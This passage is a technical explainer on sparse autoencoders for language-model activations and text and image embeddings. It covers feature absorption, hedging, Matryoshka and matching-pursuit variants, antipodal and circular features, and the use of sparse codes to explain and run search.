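Most latents in a cluster still made sense individually, but some did not. In Gemma, one cluster responded to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". "Most of" had no latent of its own and instead activated the latents for "some of" and "all of" together. Their relative strength varied with the quantity, with the "some of" latent stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger for "almost all of". In GPT-2, one latent looked like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, but in combination with the latents for other days, it marked that the day's name had no space before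 it. A labelling model given one latent at a time would miss this.

These clusters are groups of latents that fire together on single tokens. In a document's embedding, two latents can also fire together because the document covers two separate topics. Clusters in embeddings should therefore be more common and harder to interpret, although Clarke and colleagues did not test this.

### When overlap helps the model

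The features in the examples so far have had perpendicular directions. The theory of superposition suggests that a model would make the directions of features that often occur together perpendicular where it can, and let directions overlap mainly for features that rarely occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) found that realistic data can lead to the opposite arrangement.

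They used the same kind of small network as Elhage and colleagues, but replaced the synthetic features with words. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. This gave them real correlations along with features whose true values they knew. If $w_i$ is the vector that the network assigns to word $i$, its estimate of whether the word is present is

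$$\hat{a}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, a positive overlap makes each word evidence for the other, although the usual account treats interference as noise that the network has to keep small or remove with the ReLU. For example, suppose that $\|w\|^2$ for "Christmas" is 0.4, its inner product with "December" is 0.3, and its offset is −0.3. The estimate for "Christmas" is then 0.4 when both words are present and only 0.1 when "Christmas" appears alone. When "December" appears alone, the estimate is 0, so the overlap creates no false signal.

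The trained networks used this mechanism. They estimated "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real passages, but almost not at all when the input was just one of these words. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the estimate.

Such overlaps were most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. This is because filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. Relying on correlations requires a total equal only to the number of dimensions, which was 200 in the narrowest network shown. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. With 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well despite their overlaps, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU.

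This result contradicts the general claim that features overlap mainly when they rarely occur together, but not the results for independent features. It also extends an earlier finding by Elhage and colleagues that models place correlated features side by side when they run out of space. This kind of overlap is the difficult case for a sparse dictionary. If a network represents "McCartney" mostly as part of a group of Beatles words, the dictionary may recover the group and miss the individual name.

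Each vector in the experiment describes everything in a passage, so in this respect the vectors resemble document embeddings more than token activations do. However, the experiment did not use an embedding model, and its network was trained to reconstruct words rather than match texts.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption is possible because the dog latent can supply the animal direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes this option for part of the training loss. The method orders the latents and requires the first $m_1$ to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving out any sparsity penalty and auxiliary loss, the loss is

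$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \beta_i \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ latents, and every $\beta_i$ is 1 in the standard version. If the animal latent is in the first group and the dog latent is not, the first group has to reconstruct dog texts without the dog latent. An animal latent that stayed silent on dogs would then cause a large error.

But the first group is itself a small dictionary, which makes it subject to hedging. The animal latent includes some of the dog direction because this lowers its error on dog texts. Matryoshka SAEs therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging, as Chanin and colleagues point out in *Feature Hedging*. Since hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder weights and absorption adds a negative amount, they propose choosing the $\beta_i$ so that the two cancel.

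This worked almost perfectly on synthetic data with one parent and three equally frequent children, where the best weight for the inner group was 0.25. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs containing the parent, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most frequent child, and the rarest child slightly suppressed it. Real topics have very uneven frequencies, so a perfect balance is unlikely.

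On Gemma, the researchers trained dictionaries with nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several tests, including sparse probing and a test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. Higher weights for the inner groups worked better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed.

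Other results on language models are also favourable but incomplete. *HiPACE* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Matryoshka SAEs did best at moderate numbers of active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting does not make separate training runs find the same features. The method can be applied to embeddings without major changes. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it on embeddings of pixels in Earth-observation data, with one inner group and the full dictionary.

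### Matching-pursuit SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead of the loss. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, an older search method that adds one atom at a time:

1. Compare the embedding with every atom and choose the one with the largest inner product.
2. Subtract that atom's contribution from the embedding.
3. Repeat both steps on the remainder until the chosen number of steps is complete.

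For a text with animals at strength 1 and dogs at strength 0.6, the first step selects the animal atom and removes it. This leaves only the part specific to dogs, which the second step selects. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just removed, so the next atom must capture something different.

The search alone does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary contained an atom that combined "dog" and "animal" in the right proportions, the first step would select it and leave nothing for later steps to explain. The evidence that training avoids such atoms comes from a synthetic test with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but introduced spurious negative overlaps between siblings. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both parent-child and sibling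 relations, but failed when features at the same level were very similar.

On four image models, including CLIP, it explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it selected for the same input overlapped less. This helps with related topics, because their atoms can be similar without being confused within one code. However, for models such as DINOv2, the tests included vectors for individual image patches as well as whole images.

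The most relevant test for embeddings used CLIP's vectors for photographs and their captions. Ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and for text. The matching-pursuit SAE learned many latents that were active on both, and three other image and text models gave similar results. A plausible explanation is that the first steps remove the large difference between images and captions, so later steps can find what they share. Centring the image and caption vectors separately might achieve part of this with less computation. The test compared only average activations, so a latent would count as shared even if it responded to dogs in images and to bridges in captions.

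A user can also add more steps after training without increasing the reconstruction error. The method's main drawback is speed, as with other searches that add one atom at a time. The paper presents it as a way to test an assumption about hierarchies rather than as a generally better SAE, and warns that it may work poorly on data without a hierarchy.

### How to notice these faults

Users often first notice absorption when a filter misses obvious results. A user who selects texts with the "storms" latent might find many about blizzards and hail but none about hurricanes. Co-occurrence counts can reveal such cases without annotations. In the recipe given earlier, two independent latents of average density would fire together on about 30 of the 1.9 million training texts. If latents labelled "storms" and "hurricanes" never fire together, absorption is a likely explanation.

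If the texts are annotated for the property, a more direct test is to train a linear classifier for it on the original embeddings, then collect the texts that the classifier gets right but on which the corresponding latent is inactive. For each of these texts, one can calculate how much every active latent contributes to the embedding along the classifier's direction. If most of that contribution comes from one narrower latent, that latent has absorbed the property. If no latent contributes most of it, the property was probably too weak for its latent to be among the $k$ largest activations.

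The original test for language models changed latents and measured the effect on the model's answers, which is impossible with a finished embedding. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses contributions instead, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. It counts absorption as full when the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the classifier's direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. In 1,024 dimensions, about a fifth of random directions would pass the cosine threshold, so the test must rely mainly on the 40% threshold.

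Hedging shows up as weak activations on a related topic, or as search results that drift towards economics when a user strengthens the "government" feature. To check for it, a researcher can continue training with and without extra latents and see which old atoms lose part of a new atom's direction. If the "government" atom changes most when an "economics" latent appears, that indicates hedging. The check takes minutes with the recipe's small model.

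Comparing a latent's encoder weights with its atom helps to distinguish absorption from hedging. In the example of dogs and animals, full absorption lowers the cosine similarity between encoder and atom to 0.71 for both latents. Hedging changes the encoder and atom in the same way, so their similarity stays near 1. *HiPACE* instead describes hedging as a mismatch between encoder and atom, and rules it out for a group of latents because their median similarity is 0.94. According to *Feature Hedging*, however, hedging would produce a high similarity, so this check does not rule it out. A low similarity does not prove absorption either, because an encoder also has to turn away from the directions of overlapping features that occur together with its own.

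A latent may be part of a cluster if its label duplicates another's or makes little sense alone. To see whether it modifies the meaning of the latents it fires with, one can list its most frequent partners and compare texts where it fires with different ones. "Pandemic impact" in the kidney-stone example is worth checking this way, since its meaning may depend on the quality-of-life latent that fired beside it.

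## When features exclude each other, are always on or are not single directions

The faults described so far arise when a sparse model moves content from one latent to another. Others arise because some properties don't fit the form of the model. An SAE represents each feature as one direction, with a strength that is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. But formal and informal style may be opposite ends of a single direction. Nearly every text in a collection may be in English, so a feature for English would rarely be zero. The months of the year form a cycle, which takes at least two dimensions to represent.

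### Opposite features that share an atom

The two features of an antipodal pair point in opposite directions along one axis. If an SAE has only one atom for this axis, the atom's latent detects only the feature that the atom points toward, because the ReLU returns zero for the other.

Centring can create such pairs in embeddings. Suppose every text is either formal or informal, with directions $d_F$ and $d_I$, and a share $p$ of the texts is formal. Subtracting the average embedding leaves

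$$\text{formal: } (1-p)(d_F - d_I), \qquad \text{informal: } -p\,(d_F - d_I)$$

These two vectors point in opposite directions whatever the angle between $d_F$ and $d_I$ was. So two properties that exclude each other and together cover every text always form an antipodal pair after centring.

This is easy to overlook because the earlier recovery test, with its threshold of 0.90, ignores the sign of the cosine similarity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* adds two interventions to that test, using the small network with 22 represented features. For each feature, the researcher took the most similar atom and presented 500 inputs that contained only that feature. Setting the atom's activation to zero should lower the network's output for that feature and leave the other outputs unchanged. Forcing the atom on for inputs without the feature should raise the same output. The first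 intervention has no effect if the atom never fires for its feature.

| SAE | Matches examined | Atom never fires | Similarity of the silent matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ($k=4$), first audit | 22 | 2 | Above 0.9999 |
| Poor ($k=13$), first audit | 22 | 17 | One at 0.92, the others below 0.90 |
| Good, rerun | 22 | 2 | 0.9997 and 0.9998 |
| Poor, rerun | 18 | 3 | 0.986 to 0.9995 |
| Public SAE for GPT-2 small | 7 | 1 | At least 0.5 |

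The abstract describes the 17 silent matches as features that had passed the recovery threshold, but according to the main text only one had. Most of the 17 were poor matches whose latents kept falling outside the $k$ largest activations, so they have little to do with exclusion. The two silent matches in the good SAE are more interesting because their latents' directions matched the features almost perfectly.

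In the rerun, both of these came from antipodal pairs. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998 and shared the same best atom, which fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Forcing the atom's activation to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average, because the decoder multiplies the atom by its activation and a negative multiple of this atom points in the direction of feature 8. The encoder never produces a negative activation, so the atom can steer feature 8 but cannot detect it.

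The dictionary probably still captures feature 8. Given how often the features occur in this experiment, failing to reconstruct the two silent ones would alone add about 0.033 to the squared error. The total error was only 0.011, so other latents probably reconstruct them. There may be a second atom that points the other way with a slightly lower absolute similarity, which the audit would not show because it kept only the closest atom. In that case, the problem is mostly that the audit ignored sign when matching atoms to features.

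The GPT-2 test used 83 concepts, each with eight prompts that express it and eight that do not. Only seven concepts had an atom with a similarity of 0.5 or more. One of those seven matches was silent, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%, and the cause is unknown. The atom in that match was also the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either the atom mixes many features or 16 prompts are too few to estimate a concept's direction.

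A simple check for a text-embedding dictionary is to list the texts whose centred embeddings have the most negative inner products with an atom. If these texts share a property, the dictionary should have another latent for it with a roughly opposite atom. If it doesn't, one can add a copy of the original latent with the atom and encoder weights both negated, then continue training. Separate latents also suit opposite features better than a linear readout does. Shi and colleagues show that, for a sparse antipodal pair, the best linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU can explain nearly all of it.

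### Properties that most texts share

The formula for formal and informal texts also applies to a property that is almost always present. Suppose 90% of a collection is in English and the rest is in French. After centring, the English texts lie 0.1 of the distance between the two languages from the origin, and the French texts lie 0.9 of that distance from it in the opposite direction. A latent for French therefore reduces the error a lot, while a latent for English would hardly help. The offset $b_d$ already contains most of the English component, so there may be no "English" latent. Starting the offset at the geometric median strengthens this effect, because the median lies closer to the majority than the average does.

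If half the collection is English and half is French, each language can get a latent that is active on half the texts. Length and register vary by degree, so nearly every text lies on one side of the average or the other. To represent a property like length, an SAE needs one latent for longer texts and one for shorter texts, each active on about half the texts. Under TopK, ten pairs of these dense latents would take up 10 of the 32 active latents on every text, leaving fewer for other features.

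Dense latents, which researchers have often suspected are a fault of training, reflect particular directions in the activations, and training does not simply produce them regardless of the data. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* on the language model Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the space spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared again.

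Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite weights in both encoder and decoder. One would expect such pairs for properties that vary by degree. The pairs also show that an SAE can learn two latents for a single line, one for each direction.

Sun and colleagues found that some of these latents tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others tracked whether it was a content word. In one late layer, 21 of the dense latents (a fifth) promoted or suppressed next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others seemed to have no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A label written from examples in many texts would miss these distinctions. The team explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are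 noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Density can be a fault, as it was in Plascencia's synthetic experiments, where it affected the whole dictionary. A few dense latents in a mostly sparse dictionary are less worrying. The layer of Gemma with the letter latents, for example, had only about a hundred dense latents among thousands.

None of this evidence comes from text embeddings. Several of the meanings found in Gemma concern the next token and have no counterpart in a finished embedding, so dense latents in embedding models are more likely to follow language, length, register or source. A researcher can test for these by correlating a latent's activation with the logarithm of text length, or by comparing its density across languages. If the latent does follow one of these properties, a linear regression can remove that property from the embeddings before training, which frees active latents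 for other features. This makes sense only if the dictionary's users don't need the property. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes language identity from multilingual embeddings to improve search by meaning, but removing it would be a mistake for a tool that filters texts by language.

### The gap between images and text

Models such as CLIP embed images and captions in separate regions of the same space. This separation, called the modality gap, is an extreme case of a common property. Every input is either an image or a text, so the two also exclude each other.

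Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on embeddings from CLIP and three similar models. For each latent they computed the share of its average activation that came from images:

$$\frac{\bar f_{\text{image}}}{\bar f_{\text{image}} + \bar f_{\text{text}}}$$

In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1. Surprisingly, many of their atoms were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text, so these latents were not simply markers for "image" or "text".

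The activation rule explains how both can be true. Suppose images lie at +1 and captions at −1 along the gap, and a dog adds 0.5 in a perpendicular direction. A latent whose atom and encoder weights are both 0.99 × dog + 0.14 × gap points 82 degrees away from the gap. Its input is 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64 for a picture of a dog and 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36 for a caption about one, so with a threshold of 0.5 it fires only on the picture. The gap is so large that even a small component along it determines which inputs pass the threshold. The SAE can then learn another latent for dogs in captions.

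To connect such latents, Papadimitriou and colleagues multiply the similarity of two atoms by how strongly both latents fire on matching images and captions. This method linked a latent for pictures of surfboards to a group of latents for related descriptions.

The same study compared repeat training runs, and evidence of this kind is missing for text embeddings. It trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each on SigLIP2 embeddings, from different random starts. The average similarity of matched atoms was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. Some rarely used latents had clear meanings, such as yaks, but the runs didn't reliably find the same ones.

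Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that ordinary SAEs hide features that images and text share. They start from the assumption that a shared feature should have the same average squared activation in both. Their SAE uses the matching-pursuit encoder of *From Flat to Hierarchical*, and they add a small term to the loss that rewards similar codes for a matching image and caption:

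$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(f_i^{\text{image}},\, f_i^{\text{text}}\big)$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch. On synthetic data that contained features with the same direction in both kinds of input, this term raised the accuracy with which the SAE recovered their pattern of use from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, it changed nothing, which suggests that it doesn't invent shared features.

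On embeddings from six models, most latents of the new SAE responded to both images and text. A few very active latents responded to only one and behaved much like offsets. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed these single-modality latents from the reconstructions, the gap between image and text embeddings almost disappeared. Their measure of lost search performance was 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model and at most 0.021 for the other five. Centring the images and captions separately, so that both had the same average, was simpler but left the two groups clearly distinguishable and made search worse.

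The two studies reach different conclusions about whether single-modality latents carry the meaning that images and captions share, and each conclusion may be correct for its own dictionary. Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that some single-modality latents of an ordinary SAE carry shared meaning, and their loss directly rewards features shared across modalities instead. The search test is stronger evidence for shared features because it isn't part of the loss, although the test used the SAE's reconstructions rather than the original embeddings. The aligned version suits a user who wants one latent for dogs in both pictures and captions. Collections that mix short queries with long documents may have a similar gap, which one could check by computing the same activation share for queries and documents.

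### Months, circles and curves

Language models often represent the months as points on a circle, with December next to January, partly because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. No single direction can describe this circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) treat a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they can vary independently, and dog breeds might fail because each breed can have its own direction. A circle passes because its two coordinates depend on each other.

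An SAE can still reconstruct a circle by covering it with atoms. The table shows this for a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced atoms. If two neighbouring latents can be active at the same time, the reconstruction is exact in every row. The last column gives the largest sum of their activations.

| Atoms on the circle | Average squared error with one active latent | Largest sum of activations with two |
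|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Three atoms are enough to represent the circle if two can be active at once. But more atoms lower the error when only one is active, and lower the L1 penalty when two are. Training therefore favours adding more atoms, a form of feature splitting with no natural end. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle leaves every number in the table unchanged, so separate runs can divide the circle at different places. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that a circular feature is an artefact.

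*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. For a feature that fills part of a $d$-dimensional space, with at most $k < d$ latents active, an SAE needs at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms to keep the distance between a vector of length 1 and its reconstruction below $\epsilon$. With one active latent, halving that distance takes twice as many atoms for a circle and four times as many for a feature in three dimensions. The paper also proves that adding atoms lowers the L1 loss even when the existing ones can reconstruct the feature exactly. That second result does not cover TopK. In practice, the extra latents take up room in the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that covering a circle with more latents lowered the loss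 slightly, and warns that this may come at the expense of rarer features.

To find circles in real dictionaries, Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. The days of the week and the months lay on circles, in the correct order, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to add days or months. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekdays in three language models and disputes that they form a ring. If the weekdays are separate spokes with nothing between them, seven ordinary latents would describe them well.

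Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways an SAE can represent such a curve. In the best case, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve. In another, each latent covers its own stretch, as in the table with one active latent. In the intermediate case, which they call dilution, many overlapping latents fire together but no small group accounts for the curve. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and selected those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs showed dilution, since reconstructing a curve took many more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

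Latents for neighbouring stretches of a curve have overlapping atoms and may rarely fire together, even though they are pieces of one feature. The non-co-occurrence assumption predicts this pattern for separate features, so these latents make it look better supported than it is.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping latents that represent parts of the same concept. Similarity between atoms, the basis of the earlier method, did not separate colours, weekdays and temperatures, but two measures based on activity did. The first is the probability that one latent fires when another does. The second comes from a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the firing rates of all the latents. Strong exclusion also counts as a link, because latents for different stretches of a curve rarely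 fire together. The comparison used only three latents per concept, so it gives a reason to try activity-based grouping but does not prove that it is always better.

Another remedy is to change the SAE itself. The subspace-aware SAE replaces each atom with a small group of directions, and sparsity limits the number of active groups instead of active directions. In Mistral 7B, an ordinary SAE had 77 latents that responded to month names, while the subspace-aware SAE had eight groups, one of which alone contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, the subspace-aware SAE also had less absorption than an ordinary SAE of the same size, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

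None of these studies used text embeddings, where averaging could weaken circular features. If an embedding is roughly the average of its token vectors, a document that mentions both March and September contains two opposite points on the circle, which cancel. The same happens in a document that mentions June and December, so no sparse model could use this feature to tell the two documents apart. Circles should therefore be easier to find in short texts that mention one date. A circle would probably appear as a set of latents with labels such as "January", "early spring" and "summer holidays". Plotting the embeddings rebuilt from these latents alone would show whether they form a curve. If they do, a user could treat the set as one feature whose value is a position on the curve.

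### What the reconstruction error still contains

An SAE that explains 80% of the variance leaves an error typically about 45% as long as the centred embedding. Some of this error is features that are too weak to be among the $k$ largest or too rare to have a latent. The SAE itself causes the rest, for example by giving features the wrong strengths or leaving gaps between atoms on a curve.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's reconstruction error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original vector and a part that it can't. A feature with no latent often contributes to the linear part. If its direction is perpendicular to everything else, the missing part is the projection of the vector onto that direction, which a linear map can compute. Mistakes about which latents should fire depend on thresholds, which a linear map can't reproduce.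 For one layer of a Gemma model, new SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and found less readable features than those trained on the linear part. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

The nonlinear part of the error can come from curved features, so it is not necessarily noise. For the circle with 12 atoms and one active latent, a linear map predicts only about 2% of the error, although all of it comes from a real feature. A direct test on text embeddings is to train a classifier to predict a known property, such as the month a text is about, from the errors $x - \hat{x}$ alone. If it succeeds, the dictionary has left out some of the embedding's information about dates.

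## Using the features to explain, search and edit

A dictionary with missing or faulty latents can still be useful. Its usefulness is easier to test than whether its latents match true features, because most practical tasks have a simpler method to compare it with. For example, a search engine can rank texts by their original embeddings, a user can reword a query to get different results, and a researcher can train a classifier to find all texts of one kind.

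### Explaining a search result

The medical search system of Bouchacourt and Brison compares the sparse codes of a query and a document instead of their embeddings. Let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the activations of latent $i$ on the query and the document, after scaling each code to length 1. The cosine similarity is then

$$\mathrm{sim} = \sum_i f_i\, g_i$$

A latent contributes only if it is active on both texts, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. The table shows the contributions for the question about kidney stones and quality of life, limited to the four latents that best separate two passages. Passage A ranked first and answers the question. Passage B ranked sixth and is about a different disease, with kidney-stone patients as a small subgroup.

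| Latent | Activation on the query | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.594 | 0.424 |

These latents supply 77% of A's score and 76% of B's, so the full scores are about 0.77 and 0.56. "Quality of life" accounts for about half of the gap between them, and "pandemic impact" for about 15%, although neither the question nor passage A mentions a pandemic. The arithmetic is exact, but the explanation depends on how accurately the labels describe the latents.

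The second example is a search error. The query was about which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. Passage A ranked fourth, although it is about acne patients and never mentions infants. Passage B ranked 23rd, although it contains the answer: blood lipid and liver tests at the start, after one month and then every three months.

| Latent | Activation on the query | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
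|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Sum | | 0.256 | 0.143 |

Passage B lists specific tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and neither of the matching latents fired on it. The gap between the passages is also smaller than it appears in the table. The latents in the table supply only 53% of A's score and 35% of B's, which puts the full scores at about 0.48 and 0.41. This makes the gap about 0.08 instead of 0.11, so the latents not shown must favour B on balance. A user could correct the error by tripling the query's activation for "infant health", which would add 0.087 to B and nothing to A, just enough to reverse their order.

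These calculations explain the ranking by sparse codes, but a search engine that uses the original embeddings may rank the passages differently. If $w_i$ is the atom of latent $i$, the inner product of two reconstructed embeddings is, leaving out the offset,

$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

With 64 active latents on each text, this sum has 4,096 terms, and at most 64 of them pair a latent with itself. A query that activates "pregnancy" can therefore match a passage that activates "uterus" if the two atoms overlap, even when the texts share no latents. A list of shared latents leaves out the terms that pair different latents, as well as any contribution from the reconstruction error.

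Park and colleagues tested whether such lists still help people predict how an ordinary embedding model ranks passages. Annotators saw a query, two passages, and the labels and strengths of the active latents, then chose the passage they thought the model had ranked higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases. In many of these cases, a person could probably have guessed the answer from the passages alone.

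The most informative cases are those in which the model ranked the passage marked as correct below 1,000th place and another passage above it. Someone judging only by relevance would often choose wrongly in these cases, but the annotators were right 92% of the time, which suggests that the latents conveyed something about the model's mistakes. However, the dataset marks very few passages per query as correct, so some of the supposedly wrong passages may have been good answers.

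### What sparse codes cost in search accuracy

Bouchacourt and Brison measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards relevant documents among the first ten results, especially near the top. They tested on CURE and the five other medical corpora. The table gives their results for BGE, an openly available embedding model with 1,024 numbers per embedding. The "dense" version has 3,072 or more units, of which up to 1,024 can be active, and the "same size" version has 1,024 units and no sparsity.

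| Corpus | Original embeddings | 64 active latents | 256 active latents | Dense | Same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (training corpus) | 53.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Biology | 12.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Medical sciences | 27.8 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 28.6 |

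On CURE, sparse codes with 64 active latents beat the original embeddings by four points. Most of this gain comes from a contrastive loss, not from sparsity. All the trained models in the table used this loss, which is applied to the codes and trains them on CURE's matched queries and documents. Without it, the SAE with 64 active latents scored about 47.8, five points below the original embeddings. The same-size model lost 7.5 points without it, which left it no better than the original embeddings. A code with 64 active latents scores three to five points below models that had the same training.

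On all the other corpora, codes with 64 active latents did worse than the original embeddings, by 4 to 8 points. With 256 active latents, the codes were slightly better on two corpora and worse on three. The losses were larger for Google's Gemini embeddings, which were much better to begin with on these five corpora. Even with 256 active latents, they lost 4 to 7 points on each.

Bouchacourt and Brison argue that sparsity helps a model trained on one corpus work on more distant ones. The clearest support is from the Gemini embeddings on the medical sciences corpus, where the dense model's score fell from 52.5 to 38.7 and the sparse model's only to 47.9. But the dense model's score did not fall when it was trained without the contrastive loss. Sparsity reduced the drop caused by adapting the model to CURE, and a user who cares mainly about other collections could avoid that drop by keeping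 the original embeddings.

Larger dictionaries also made search worse. With 128 active latents, the BGE score on MIRIAD fell from 71.8 to 68.5 and then 64.5 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 9,216 and then 21,504 latents. Feature splitting could explain this, and absorption would have a similar effect. If a large dictionary has separate latents for kidney-stone surgery and kidney-stone diets, a general question about kidney stones and a passage about surgery may no longer share a latent, even though their original embeddings would still be close together.

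A different loss can keep the model's own ranking. Hao Kang and colleagues trained SAEs on BGE embeddings of a general web-search dataset and added a Kullback–Leibler term, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Such a term can convert a query's similarities to several documents into probabilities $p_j$, do the same for the reconstructed embeddings to get $\hat p_j$, and penalise

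$$\sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\hat p_j}$$

This approach needs no labels for relevant documents and preserves the model's mistakes as well as its successes, so it is suited to explaining an existing search engine. The contrastive loss is suited to improving one when matched pairs are available.

Kang and colleagues also showed that changing latents can improve search results, but Bouchacourt and Brison object to the test. The experiment used the relevant documents to choose which latents to strengthen, then measured how far the same documents rose in the ranking. This is like copying words from the answer into the query. The result shows that the latents contain information about relevance, but a user who doesn't yet know the answer might not find the right ones.

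Some edits remove information, as LangSAE does with language identity. Suppose each embedding is 0.8 times a vector for meaning plus 0.6 times a perpendicular vector for language, all of length 1. An English query and a French passage with the same meaning have a similarity of 0.64. An English passage whose meaning matches only half as well scores $0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68$ and ranks higher. Without the language part, the scores are 1 and 0.5. Subtracting each language's average embedding would have the same effect in this example, so it is the obvious baseline for a method like LangSAE.

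### An index of latents

Sparse codes have a second possible advantage, which is cost. Traditional search engines use an inverted index, which lists for every word the documents that contain it. To answer a query, the engine reads only the lists for the query's words. Park and colleagues built the same kind of index with latents in place of words, storing only the strongest latents of each passage. The score of a passage is

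$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i} \tilde f_i\, \tilde g_i \,\log\frac{N}{1+n_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of passages and $n_i$ the number on which latent $i$ is active. The adjusted activations $\tilde f_i$ and $\tilde g_i$ grow more and more slowly as the originals increase, so one very strong latent cannot dominate. The score also corrects for passages with a high total activation. Because of the logarithm, a latent active on 1% of passages counts 6.6 times as much as one active on half of them. This reduces the influence of dense latents for properties such as length or register.

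The table compares this index with three other methods on 8.8 million web passages. BM25 is the standard formula for matching words. SPLADE uses a neural network to weight words, including related words that the text does not contain. The accuracy measure, MRR@10, scores each query as one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and averages these scores.

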